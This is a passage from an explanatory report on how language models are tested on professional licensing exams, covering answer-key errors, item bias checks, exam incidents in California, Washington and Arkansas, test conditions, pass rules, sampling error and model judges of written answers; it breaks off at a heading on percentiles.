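The ratings are based on public documents, so a team that checked its answers but did not write about it would be rated as having done nothing. The ratings also describe procedures rather than count wrong answers. Maintenance and feedback still directly affect the answer key, because errors are found after publication. Five user reports prompted the correction of 741 questions in KMMLU, while MedQA had no process for adopting its sources' corrections.

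### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 3% of a test's questions and that a model answers 97% of the questions correctly. The model would score about 94%. It earns 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1% of the total marks, on the questions with a correct key. On the rest, its correct answers are marked wrong, and it gains a mark only when it happens to choose the same wrong option as the key. This adds about 0.03 percentage points on a four-option test.

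If the wrong keys fall at random, they take a similar amount from every strong model. A two-point lead shrinks only to about 1.9 points, so the order survives. The trouble starts when a model has learned the key's mistakes, for instance from a website that carries the same wrong answers:

| Model | Right on correctly keyed questions | Answer on wrongly keyed questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | The true answer | 97.0% |
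| B | 99% | Almost always the true answer | 96.0% |
| C | 97% | Almost always the true answer | 94.1% |
| D | 97% | The key's wrong answer | 97.1% |

Model D knows no more than model C and scores higher than model A, which never makes a mistake.

On a MedQA leaderboard that the testing company Vals AI last updated in April 2026, the top three models scored 96.52%, 96.38% and 96.37%. The gap between first and third is about two questions out of 1,273, while the physicians' unanimous estimate of 2.9% implies about 37 wrong answer keys. Correcting a handful of them could reorder the three models. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have stopped rising.

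Errors in real answer keys do not seem to be random. When the Gemini researchers removed the questions that their physicians had unanimously rejected, their model's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. For the rise to be that small, the model must have agreed with the official answer on roughly 80% of the rejected questions. Some of those questions may have been answerable without the missing information, and the physicians may have been wrong about others. The model may also have seen some of the official answers in training.

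The choice of which questions to check can also bias a corrected score. Liu and colleagues checked only the 63 MedQA questions that o1 got wrong and found that 26 (41%) were faulty. Dropping those 26 raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. But 97% is too high, because faulty questions on which o1 happened to match the key stay in the test and count as correct. To avoid this, researchers can review every question, or a random sample, before they see any model's answers.

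## Fairness and transparency of the exam

An exam can be unfair to some candidates even if its answer key is perfect. Exam boards have several procedures to prevent this, but only some of them work when the candidate is a language model. An exam's fairness to people also affects how a model's score is interpreted, because researchers compare models with human pass marks, pass rates and percentiles.

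### Fair conditions and fair questions

Buckendahl separates the substance of an exam from its procedure. The substance should be at the right level, unbiased and, through equating, comparable from one version to the next. The procedure should give candidates adequate notice and mark everyone in the same way. The State Bar of California, which runs the state's exam for lawyers, must give two years' notice of any change that would require substantially different preparation, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). Candidates also need the same time limit, the same permitted materials and working equipment.

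Before the exam, reviewers look for wording that favours some candidates for reasons unrelated to the job. For example, a contracts question that depends on knowing how a baseball season works is harder for somebody who grew up in Lagos, even if they understand contracts as well as other candidates do. Candidates' appeals can catch some flaws that reviewers miss, such as a question with two defensible answers.

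Reviewers can disagree about wording, so boards also look for bias in the answers. They check for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Analysts usually sort candidates by their score on the whole exam and compare the groups' results on the item within each score band, because an overall difference may only mean that one group knows more.

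Suppose that 1,000 candidates speak English at home and 1,000 speak another language. The first group has 600 high scorers and 400 low scorers, and the second has 400 and 600. These are the shares who answer two items correctly:

| | English at home | Another language at home |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, high scorers | 80% | 80% |
| Item 1, low scorers | 50% | 50% |
| Item 1, everyone | 68% | 62% |
| Item 2, high scorers | 80% | 65% |
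| Item 2, low scorers | 50% | 35% |
| Item 2, everyone | 68% | 47% |

Item 1 has an overall gap of six points between the groups but no differential item functioning (DIF), because candidates with similar scores do equally well on it whichever group they are in. Item 2 has DIF, because the second group does 15 points worse in both score bands.

Analysts often combine the bands into one number, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. In each band they multiply the first group's correct answers by the second group's wrong answers, and the first group's wrong answers by the second group's correct answers. Both bands have 1,000 candidates, so they carry equal weight and the ratio for item 2 is (480 × 140 + 200 × 390) ÷ (120 × 260 + 200 × 210), or about 2. The odds of a correct answer are about twice as high for English speakers as for comparable candidates in the other group. For item 1 the ratio is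 exactly 1.

A high ratio is a reason to review the item, but it does not prove bias. Item 2 might contain an obscure idiom, or it might test close reading of a lease, a skill lawyers need. The method can also miss bias that affects the whole exam. If every item were harder for the second group, its members' total scores would fall too. Analysts would then match them with less able candidates among the English speakers, and no single item would stand out.

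### What carries over to a model

A stable answer key and pass mark still apply when a language model takes the exam. The deadline for filing a claim, for example, is the same whoever answers the question, and a pass mark that a panel has already set does not change with the test taker. Equating still applies only if the researcher can get the board's conversion from correct answers to scaled scores, which some boards do not release. Equal conditions have to be redefined, because a model does not need a quiet room, but its score can change with the prompt and the tools it has. A model also cannot appeal, so someone else has to dispute a bad answer key.

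The bias checks that boards run on their exams do not carry over to language models. Boards test items for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing groups of human candidates, but a biased model would mainly harm clients and patients, who do not take the exam. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 medical questions correctly, and 20 of the 200 are about pregnant patients. If six of its ten errors are among those 20, the model is wrong on 30% of the questions about pregnant patients and on about 2% of the others. Its overall score is still 95%, and the board's DIF analysis would not detect the difference.

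Researchers can also report errors separately for each type of client or patient, though few exams have enough questions about each type. They can also change a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a patient's ethnicity or first language, and count how often the model's answer changes.

### Whether the exams justify keeping people out

Even an exam with no differential item functioning (DIF) excludes people. Caldwell (2015) argues in *Licensing exams get a failing grade* that exams for psychotherapists do so without evidence that they make therapy safer. On a California exam for family therapists in early 2013, 86% of candidates passed on the first attempt, 74% on the second and just over half on later attempts. If everyone who failed tried again, about 98% would pass within three attempts.

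Caldwell found no study linking therapists' exam scores to safe practice. He also cites research on teachers and nurses in which exams did not seem to improve safety or effectiveness but disproportionately excluded Hispanic candidates and people who did not speak English at home. He concedes that those results may not apply to therapists. He would limit the exam to law, ethics and crisis intervention, and allow enough time for people still learning English.

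Buckendahl's slides, written for the board that licenses family therapists in California, give the usual reply that the exam tests minimum competence in tasks the job requires and cannot make up for inequalities that began long before it. He writes that removing those inequalities would require assigning students and teachers to schools at random from early childhood. Any alternative route to a licence would also have to meet the profession's testing standards.

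If the DIF checks find nothing, the reply answers the claim that the exam causes the gap between groups, but it does not address the missing evidence on safety. Disciplinary records provide some evidence for doctors, though Caldwell could find none for therapists. Where nobody has shown that passing makes human practitioners safer, a model's pass is poor evidence that the model is safe.

### Published and secret questions

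Anyone can check a published question, dispute its answer key and run the test again on a new model, although published questions can contaminate a model's training data. Keeping questions secret avoids this, but outsiders then cannot verify a claimed score because they cannot see whether the questions were sound, whether the researcher left some out or whether the marking was generous.

Secrecy can also hide the quality of an exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the multiple-choice questions for most American bar exams. It does not publish statistics on how those questions perform, so when California wrote its own, the State Bar could not compare them with the NCBE's.

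The State Bar of California did publish such statistics about its own exam in *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a 2025 petition. One table gives the subject of 29 questions and the share of candidates who chose each option, but omits the text of the questions. On one criminal law question, 56% chose A and only 18% chose the official answer, C, but the State Bar still counted the question towards candidates' scores. Readers can use the table to challenge that decision, and a model trained on it would learn almost nothing about the question.

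Benchmark authors can make similar compromises. They can test models on a new exam paper and then publish it, after which it is no longer a fresh test. They can publish half the questions and keep the rest secret, so that a much higher score on the published half would warn that a model may have seen those questions in training. Or they can give the secret questions to an independent tester. Authors who plan to publish later can also release a cryptographic hash of the file before testing. This is a short code that would change if anybody altered the questions or the answer key.

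### California, February 2025

The State Bar wanted to save money by letting candidates take the exam at home. The NCBE does not allow remote use of its questions, so in August 2024 the State Bar hired the test preparation company Kaplan to write new ones. That left six months for work that can take the NCBE three years. In October staff noticed that some topics had too few questions, and they asked ACS Ventures, the consultancy that analysed the exam's statistics, to write more.

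The State Bar's petition confirms that ACS wrote prompts and ran them through OpenAI's ChatGPT. ACS standardised the structure of the draft questions but did not check them for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Panels of lawyers and law teachers later made those checks, without knowing where each question came from. Staff had not clearly told the State Bar's leaders about the use of AI.

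The resulting exam had 200 multiple-choice questions from three sources, which the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares:

| Source | Questions | With statistical problems | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
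| State Bar's exam for first-year law students | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

If the 29 AI-drafted questions had had problems at the same rate as questions from the other two sources, four or five would have been affected. The State Bar removed six of the 29 because weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to answer them correctly. Testing specialists call this negative discrimination, a term unrelated to bias between groups.

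The AI drafts did better on legal accuracy. The State Bar's subject-matter expert flagged six of the 200 questions as possibly wrong in law. Four came from Kaplan, two came from the first-year exam, and none were AI drafts. The AI drafts that stayed in the exam also separated strong from weak candidates almost as well as the other questions did.

Expert review missed many of the weak questions. The panels had raised concerns about 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later removed, and the expert had approved all 25 that he saw in his first review. The NCBE uses two experts for each of seven subjects, while California had one person for all of them. The State Bar told the court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam. That is true only if his last reading counts as a review, and he did it twelve days before the exam, when the State Bar had already printed the materials.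 The California State Auditor found that he had not seen 23 of the questions in his earlier review. ACS also ran the panels and analysed the results, with its employee Buckendahl leading the analysis, so it helped to judge its own questions.

During the exam, the software froze and crashed. Of 4,231 candidates, 728 did not answer all the multiple-choice questions that counted. The State Bar asked the state's supreme court to let it estimate the missing answers of candidates who had completed at least two thirds of those questions. The scoring adjustments raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%, compared with 34% a year earlier. Fortune reported that Leah Wilson, then the State Bar's executive director, expressed confidence in the questions. The court approved the adjustments but said it "remains concerned" about the undisclosed use of AI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices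 Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). It ordered a return to the NCBE's questions for July.

A benchmark built on this exam would include 29 questions that the State Bar did not count. Its pass mark would come from a standard that the State Bar recommended for that sitting only. Some of the human scores would be estimates, and software failures would have lowered some of the others. A model that beat the average candidate might do so partly because of these failures. If ChatGPT were tested, it would also be answering questions that an earlier version of it had drafted.

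### The NextGen bar exam, July 2026

The NCBE's new exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, focuses on practical skills and runs entirely on computers. In May 2026 NCBE (2026) published a report on the exam's development, including results from a January trial, and announced that it was ready. Candidates in ten states and territories first took the exam on 28 July.

Network problems disrupted bar exam sites in Maryland, Missouri and Washington State (NCBE, 2026). Many candidates in Missouri started late, according to KBIA's *Network issue delays Missouri bar exam administration on Tuesday* (2026). In Washington, the organisers cancelled the exam for most candidates, nearly 700 people according to Hill's *Bar candidates impacted by Washington exam cancellation receive refunds* (2026). The Washington State Bar Association (2026) blamed a technical failure at the venue. Deborah Jones Merritt,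 a retired law professor, told the ABA Journal that many people had predicted such problems in large convention centres, and asked what would happen in New York, where about 10,000 people take the July exam.

Even an exam with excellent questions can provide a poor comparison between models and people. According to NCBE's *In Washington, 171 Examinees Complete NextGen UBE Make-Up Exam* (2026), only 171 people took Washington's replacement exam in September. The state offered others admission without an exam. July candidates received a score and a national percentile. NCBE's *July 2026 Washington NextGen UBE Makeup Exam Information* explains that the September group received no percentile because no other state held the exam that month, but that their scores were unaffected.

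A researcher could compare a model's score with the pass mark in either month, but interpreting a percentile would take more care. The July reference population is missing most of Washington's candidates, and the September group includes only people from one state who chose to come back and had an extra month to study.

### Arkansas, December 2026

On 7 December 2026 the Arkansas Supreme Court ordered the suspension of law licences after finding that its own exam office had reported passing scores for people who had failed. *Arkansas finds 82 who shouldn't have passed the bar* (Hill, 2026) reports that the 82 people identified so far scored between 240 and 269, below the 270 the state requires. The suspensions begin on 15 January 2027. If a lawyer challenges a suspension, the state must prove that the lawyer did not pass. Most of the lawyers can keep working under supervision until April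 2028.

Reason's *Arkansas Bar Official Allegedly Transferred Points from Some Bar Examinees to Others* (2026) reproduces the court's earlier statement of 5 November, which describes evidence that an official took points from some candidates and gave them to others in the same sitting. The changes may have caused at least one person who should have passed to fail, and at least one top scorer lost first place. The former official faces 65 felony counts and has pleaded not guilty. Investigators found no evidence that any of the candidates who benefited knew about the changes.

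The court could correct the results only because some of the original records survived after about 11,400 files were deleted or made inaccessible. According to NEA Report's *Chief Justice's Son Among 82 Wrongly Given Passing Scores* (2026), investigators found spreadsheets showing both the essay marks that examiners gave and the marks that the office reported, which allowed the NCBE to recalculate the results of five sittings. Three consecutive sittings, from July 2021 to July 2022, account for 60 of the 82 wrongly given passing scores. The justices wrote of their own part in supervising the office, "We do not minimize that institutional responsibility."

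None of this affects the questions, the answer key or the pass mark, so a benchmark that used only those would be sound. But the published pass rates for those sittings are too high. The problem might not show up in the average score, because if the official added as many points as she removed, the average would stay the same while more people passed.

The case could also provide evidence on how well people who failed a licensing exam do the job, which is usually missing. The court is reviewing the cases these lawyers handled. Washington's candidates who were able to join the profession without the exam could provide more evidence. Neither group is a random sample, and the Arkansas lawyers all came within 30 points of passing, so their work would reveal little about how people who fail badly would perform.

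### What to disclose

Candidates in California learned about the AI drafts only after the exam, and the altered scores in Arkansas went undetected for years. An exam board can publish the following without giving away a question it wants to use again:

- who wrote and reviewed the questions, and whether AI drafted any of them
- the difficulty, discrimination and DIF results for each question, and which questions it did not count and why
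- how it set the pass mark, and the conversion from correct answers to scaled scores
- pass rates for first attempts and repeat attempts, and for different groups of candidates
- any disruption, estimated answers or later corrections to results
- old questions, with their answer keys, once it has stopped using them

A benchmark author relies on what the board publishes and has to add more:

- the exam, the sitting, the source of the key and the date of the law or guidelines it follows
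- every question left out, including those with images and essays, and every key changed
- whether the questions were public before the model's training cutoff
- any model that drafted, translated or filtered the questions, especially if it is also one of the models tested
- the model version, prompt, tools and number of attempts, with the model's answers or, for secret questions, the name of an outsider who checked the marking
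- the group behind any human average or percentile, and what happened on the day those people took the exam
- errors by type of client or patient, where there are enough questions to count them

Disclosure still depends on the honesty of whoever keeps the records. The Arkansas court has asked outside groups about auditing its exam procedures, and in California only a state audit established which questions the expert had reviewed in time. For a benchmark, the closest equivalent is to have someone with no stake in the result rerun the test.

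## Running the exam and deciding whether the model passed

A board gives its human candidates one paper, one sitting and a fixed number of hours. A researcher who gives the same exam to a language model has to choose most of these conditions, and a single choice can shift the score enough to change whether the model passes.

### Setting the conditions

Each question reaches the model inside a prompt that tells it what to do and how to give its answer. Older models did much better when the prompt also told them to reason step by step. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on two mock versions of the second CFA exam. GPT-4 scored 55.7% when the prompt asked only for the answer and 69.9% when it asked for reasoning first. The paper assumed a pass mark of 60%, so GPT-4 passed only with the second prompt. Newer reasoning models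 work through a problem without being told to, and adding the instruction changed their multiple-choice scores by little more than two points in either direction.

The language of the instructions can also affect a model's score. Hong and colleagues gave 11 models the same Korean questions with instructions in Korean and in English. Most scores on the licensing exams changed by less than two percentage points, but Llama 4 Scout scored 58.1% with English instructions and 28.7% with Korean ones. It ended its answers with the English phrase "The best answer is" even after Korean instructions, so the program that extracted the answers probably missed some of them. Hong and colleagues reported each model's results in whichever language gave it the higher average, which biases the results slightly in the models' favour.

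Collecting the answers can go wrong in other ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The program that collected the answers took the first a, b or c that stood alone in each reply. In Polish, "a" is also an everyday word meaning "and" or "but", so a model that explained itself before answering could be recorded as choosing option a. Two of the models were limited to a few words. The third, an open-weight Polish model called Bielik, almost always added an explanation. Reading a sample of its replies would show whether it lost any marks this way.

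Researchers also have to decide whether the model may look things up. Candidates for most licences may not, so a claim that a model passed under the board's rules requires a closed-book test. Many studies also try retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock CFA exams, with and without passages from the official curriculum. On Level I, the model o1 scored 94.8% both ways. On Level III, the passages raised its score from 79.1% to 87.7%, or 19 more correct answers out of 220. The 79.1% is the figure to compare with candidates' scores, because candidates had to memorise the curriculum.

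Retrieval also gives researchers more set-ups to try. Karp and colleagues compared several on 249 questions from earlier years, and the most elaborate one raised GPT-4.1 from 77.9% to 88.4%. They then entered the models for the 2025 exam without seeing the questions beforehand, under the candidates' time limits, and submitted one set of answers for each model. The elaborate set-up scored 74%. When they tried the others afterwards, a simpler one reached 84%. If the paper had reported only the 84%, it would have presented a set-up that nobody could have justified choosing before seeing the marks. The examiners had expected more than 90%, and according to the paper, they believed that a person with the full text of the law would have answered every question correctly.

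Time limits rarely matter for a model that answers in seconds, but they can when the set-up sends many requests to a company's servers. In the one-hour Polish multiple-choice test, Claude 4 Sonnet hit its provider's request limit and answered only 30 of the 50 questions, 20 of them correctly. Karp and colleagues report both its mark under exam rules (40%) and its accuracy on the questions it reached (66.6%), since the request limit partly accounts for the lower figure.

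For a model, the closer equivalent of time is the amount of reasoning the researcher allows. Hong and colleagues varied this for two models, and overall scores on the Korean exams rose with more reasoning, though the gains varied by exam. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode raised its score from 68.3% to 78.9% on the exam for public accountants, which involves a lot of calculation. Its score fell from 55.6% to 50.0% on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare documents for courts and land registries. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the lack of any gain makes sense, because a model that has never learned a Korean registration rule cannot work it out by thinking longer.

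Most models also answer a little differently each time, so averaging several runs gives a better estimate of the typical score than a single run. Taking the majority answer from several attempts tests a different system, which is more expensive to run. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models on mock questions for the third CFA exam. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 61.8% for one direct answer, 69.1% for the majority of three reasoned answers and 69.6% for the majority of five, while the average cost of a test rose from about $0.26 to $2.84.

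Picking the best result after marking is harder to defend, because a human candidate cannot take each half of the exam several times and keep the best score from each. Shetty and colleagues' top score of 79.1%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, averages the model's best multiple-choice score and its best essay score, which came from different prompting methods.

Researchers must either drop exam questions that contain images or test models that can process them. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) tested such models on the Korean licensing exam for physicians, applying the official pass rule to 281 questions from 2022 and 307 from 2023. All five proprietary models passed in both years, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.0% on the largest part of the 2022 exam. Gemini 3.0 Pro also had the highest score among the models tested in *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean questions with images from many disciplines, but that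 score was only 52.4%. A model that does well on medical images may therefore not be able to handle, say, the drawings in an architect's exam.

### Pass rules

Many exams use only an overall mark, so that strength in one subject makes up for weakness in another. Others also set a floor for each subject. The usual Korean rule, 40% in every subject and 60% on average, can produce results like these:

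| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 35 | 72.5 | Fail |
| Candidate B | 65 | 62 | 60 | 57 | 61.0 | Pass |

Candidate A averages more than 11 points higher but fails because of the 35. The floor protects the public from a professional who knows most of the job well but hardly knows one part of it. A pharmacist, for example, has to know the law on dispensing drugs as well as what the drugs do. The floor matters more for language models than for people, because people who have taken the same degree have usually studied every subject on the exam, whereas a model's training data may include a great deal about chemistry and very little about Korean pharmacy law.

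Some exams have rules that are harder to copy. The Korean exam for judicial scriveners requires at least 40% in each subject but sets no minimum average. The lawyers' exam has no fixed pass mark and instead passes a certain proportion of candidates, those with the highest marks, so Hong and colleagues used the usual cut-off of 900 points out of 1,660, or 54.2%. On the written part of the Polish exam, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100, and a single "cardinal error" means failing whatever the score.

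Hong and colleagues left out the later stages of the Korean exams, which have written questions, so a "pass" in their results means that the model met the official passing percentages on the multiple-choice questions they could use.

### The Korean licences

KMMLU-Pro, the set of 14 licensing exams that Hong and colleagues assembled from recent papers, shows how much the pass rule can change a comparison. These are some of their results from 2025:

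| Model | Average accuracy | Licences passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.1% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 77.7% | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.5% | 10 |
| o3 | 73.6% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1% | 4 |

OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, but Claude with thinking passed two more exams. Hong and colleagues conclude that balanced knowledge across subjects matters as well as average accuracy. No model passed the exams for judicial scriveners and public accountants, the only two that Claude failed. Claude answered 78.9% of the questions on the accountants' exam correctly, far above the 60% average it needed, so under the rule described above it must have scored below 40% in at least one subject.

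Most models passed most of the medical exams and failed most of the legal ones. The model o1 scored 96.7% on the physicians' exam and 49.3% on the lawyers' exam. Legal questions also caused failures on exams for other professions. Three models, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, scored more than 85% overall on the pharmacists' exam but failed it because they fell below the minimum score for the pharmacy law subject.

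Researchers still use these questions. *KLEAR* (2026), for example, uses them to distinguish a question's demand for knowledge from its demand for applying that knowledge. But the pass counts are for models that now have successors. For physicians, *KorMedMCQA-V* provides newer results, and proprietary models now pass routinely. The 2025 counts for the legal and tax exams are the most likely to be out of date, as Claude Fable 5's 79.4% on the Japanese tax accountants' exam in 2026 suggests.

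### How much of a pass is luck

A score on one exam paper estimates how the model would do on all the questions the board might have asked. If the questions are a random sample and the model's chance of answering each one correctly is p, the standard error of the score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the score on one paper and the model's long-run average. For 150 questions and a model near a 60% pass mark, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 60% gives a range of 52% to 68%, so a model that scores 64% could have a long-run average below the pass mark. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, or 600.

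The Korean lawyers' exam has 150 questions, so the 54.2% cut-off requires 82 correct answers. Claude passed with 84 when it used thinking and failed with 80 when it didn't. Both scores are within half a standard error of the cut-off, so another year's paper could easily have reversed the two results. The 0.4-point gap between o1 and Claude in average accuracy is similarly uncertain, because each score, on 2,822 questions, has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

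Subject floors make luck more important because each subject has fewer questions than the whole exam. The first part of the Korean physicians' exam has 20 questions, so a candidate needs eight correct answers to reach the 40% floor. A model that averages 50% on such questions in the long run would miss the floor about 13% of the time, and one that averages 30% would clear it about 23% of the time. The number of licensing exams a model passes therefore depends partly on a few questions in a few subjects, although it also reflects weaknesses in individual subjects that an average score can hide.

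Running the same paper ten times does not remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs average out the variation in the model's answers, but the questions stay the same, and the model may happen to know unusually many of them. Only adding questions, such as those from several years' papers, reduces the error. A researcher who claims only that the model passed the 2025 paper can ignore this error, but few readers are interested in that paper alone.

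### Passing the CFA exams

The three CFA exams make a good test of pass rules because the last one combines multiple choice with constructed responses. Patel and colleagues collected 980 mock questions: 540 for Level I, 176 for Level II and 264 for Level III, half of which need written answers. The Level I and II questions came from CFA Institute's own practice material and the Level III questions from AnalystPrep, a commercial preparation company. These are the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

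| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written | Level III, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% | 76.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
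| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |

The highest score in the study was 97.6%, which Gemini 3.0 Pro reached on Level I when it was not instructed to reason. The abstract wrongly attributes this score to Level II, where the best was GPT-5's 94.3%, so it is safer to quote figures from the results table.

Nobody outside CFA Institute knows the pass mark as a percentage, and it changes from paper to paper because of equating, so researchers rely on estimates to decide whether these scores pass. For Levels I and II, Patel and colleagues used an earlier study's rule, which Yao and colleagues say came from online forum discussions. The rule requires 70% overall and 60% in every topic on Level I, and 60% overall and 50% in every topic on Level II.

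Patel and colleagues required an average of 63% across the two halves of Level III, a figure they took from an exam-preparation website. Shetty and colleagues cite the same website for a pass mark of 63% in one part of their paper and 65% in another. Yao and colleagues, who tested only the multiple-choice questions, used 60%.

The choice of pass mark doesn't affect the leading models, which score at least ten points above every estimate in the table, but it matters for models that score close to those estimates. The finance model Palmyra-fin averaged 63.4% in Shetty and colleagues' study, so it passed at 63% and failed at 65%. The same is true of GPT-4o in Patel and colleagues' study, where it averaged 63.2% when prompted for a direct answer. GPT-4 missed the 63% mark by one point with reasoning, but would have passed the multiple-choice half under Yao and colleagues' overall mark.

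Ethics was the weak topic on the first two levels. GPT-5 got 4 of the 24 Level II ethics questions wrong, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 5 wrong, and Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 11 wrong. Ethics made up 14% of the Level II questions but almost half of Grok 4's Level II errors. None of the six newest models made a mistake in quantitative methods or economics at that level. Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness in the smaller model o3-mini, which scored 58.3% on 60 Level II ethics questions and 79.8% on the exam as a whole. Adding passages from the curriculum did not raise its ethics score, which suggests that it had trouble applying the rules to a case rather than recalling them.

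Questions about a professional code leave much more room for disagreement over the right answer than bond-price calculations do, as one of GPT-5's errors shows. In the question, an analyst and his supervisor build an investment model in their own time and show it to their employer, whose research director says it does not meet the firm's needs. They then sell it to a pension manager and tell the employer about the sale. GPT-5 decided that both had broken the code because they lacked the employer's written consent. According to the answer key, neither had broken it, because they had offered the model to the firm first and disclosed the sale.

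With only 24 questions, though, the difference between 4 and 5 errors is too small to be meaningful, and the pattern did not hold on Level III. On that exam, Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 ethics questions right but missed 8 of the 12 performance measurement questions, and GPT-5 missed 9 of those 12.

### Marking written answers with another model

Because qualified markers are slow and expensive, most researchers use a language model to mark written answers. The model receives the case, the question, a reference answer, the marking scheme and the candidate's answer, and returns a score with a short justification. Patel and colleagues used o4-mini to mark all the written answers on Level III.

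Patel and colleagues warn that model judges tend to prefer longer answers that sound thorough, even when the extra text adds nothing correct. Their own results are consistent with this. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score from 86.6% to 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 73.4% to 79.0%, while both models' multiple-choice scores on the same exam fell slightly. The judge also saw the reasoning, which makes the answers longer. But human candidates can also earn marks for showing their working, and Patel and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from length. Padding some finished answers with text that adds no new content would test whether length alone raises their marks.

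Shetty and colleagues had a certified CFA grader and GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, mark the same 989 answers, 43 from each of 23 models. The two gave exactly the same mark about 70% of the time. On average the human gave 68.4% and the judge 62.8%, so the judge was stricter here. They suggest two reasons: they had instructed the judge to be strict, and the reference answers were more concise than the models' answers. If the second is right, the models lost marks for longer answers in this study.

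The average difference of 5.6 points hides wide variation:

| Model that wrote the answers | Human grader | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 54.4% | +14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5% | 57.7% | +12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 75.2% | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1's predecessor, Opus 4 | 81.9% | 76.5% | +5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 81.2% | −2.7 |
| o4-mini | 79.9% | 83.2% | −3.3 |

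The human grader put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the judge put o4-mini first. On the essays alone, 15 of the 23 models reached 65% with the human grader and 10 did with the judge. The largest gap between the two was on answers by GPT-4.1, the judge itself, so it was not favouring its own work. Some of the 70% agreement would be expected by chance, because the questions were worth about three and a half points each on average and two markers would often choose the same whole number. There was only one human grader, so the results don't show how far two qualified people would have differed.

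The Polish study had a whole committee of examiners. The practical part of the exam gives candidates the facts of a dispute and two hours to write a judgment. Karp and colleagues submitted one judgment from each of three models, and the official jury marked them by the usual criteria. The researchers also gave the judgments to GPT-4o, together with the same criteria and the correct legal analysis:

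| Model | Use of legal provisions, jury (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, jury (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The jury failed all three judgments, but they would have passed comfortably on GPT-4o's marks. GPT-4o also missed differences between the judgments, with only five points between its highest and lowest marks compared with 29 for the jury. Their marks were close only on style and language, where the jury gave GPT-4.1 seven points out of ten and GPT-4o gave it eight.

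Under the official rule, the models would have failed even with higher marks, because the jury found cardinal errors in all three judgments. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, Claude cited articles of law that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 based its reasoning on a legal problem that was not in the case. The examiners admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance, and one said that GPT-4.1's "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A marking scheme that adds up points for separate qualities cannot fail an answer for a single such error unless the judge checks for these errors as a separate step.

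Three answers and one judge from 2024 are a small sample, and the jury marked the answers after the real candidates had finished, so it presumably knew that models had written them. Newer models might also write better judgments and mark them better. But the CFA judge was about six points too strict and the Polish one 51 to 77 points too generous, so a researcher cannot correct a judge's marks by a standard amount and has to check them on the exam in question. Two qualified examiners could mark a sample of the answers without knowing who wrote them, which would show how much they differ from each other and from the judge. If the judge's errors are larger than the model's distance from the pass mark, the examiners need to mark the remaining answers too.

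## Comparing the model with human candidates

When a language model passes an exam, its developer often reports how it compares with people, usually as a percentile, the share of a reference population that scored lower. "Better than 90% of candidates" is easier to grasp than 298 points out of 400, but it is hard to interpret without knowing who those candidates were.

### How a score becomes a percentile

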